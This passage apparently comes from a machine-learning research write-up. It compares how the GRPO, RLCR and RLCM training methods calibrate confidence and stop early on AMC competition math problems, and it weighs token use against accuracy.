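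Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared their models on AMC, a set of competition problems, using Learn then Test with both kinds of threshold. All the models met the target error rates, but GRPO used extra tokens to exceed the target accuracy. RLCR's accuracy changed in steps because moving a threshold between two commonly stated confidences has no effect. RLCM followed the target most closely and used substantially fewer tokens than GRPO at similar accuracy.

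AMC is also the mathematics test on which RLCM's final confidence was worse calibrated than GRPO's. RLCM's advantage in early stopping therefore can't come from better calibration at the end of the trace. It more likely comes from its confidence estimates earlier in the trace, which may reflect RLCM's better-trained probe as much as the margin reward.
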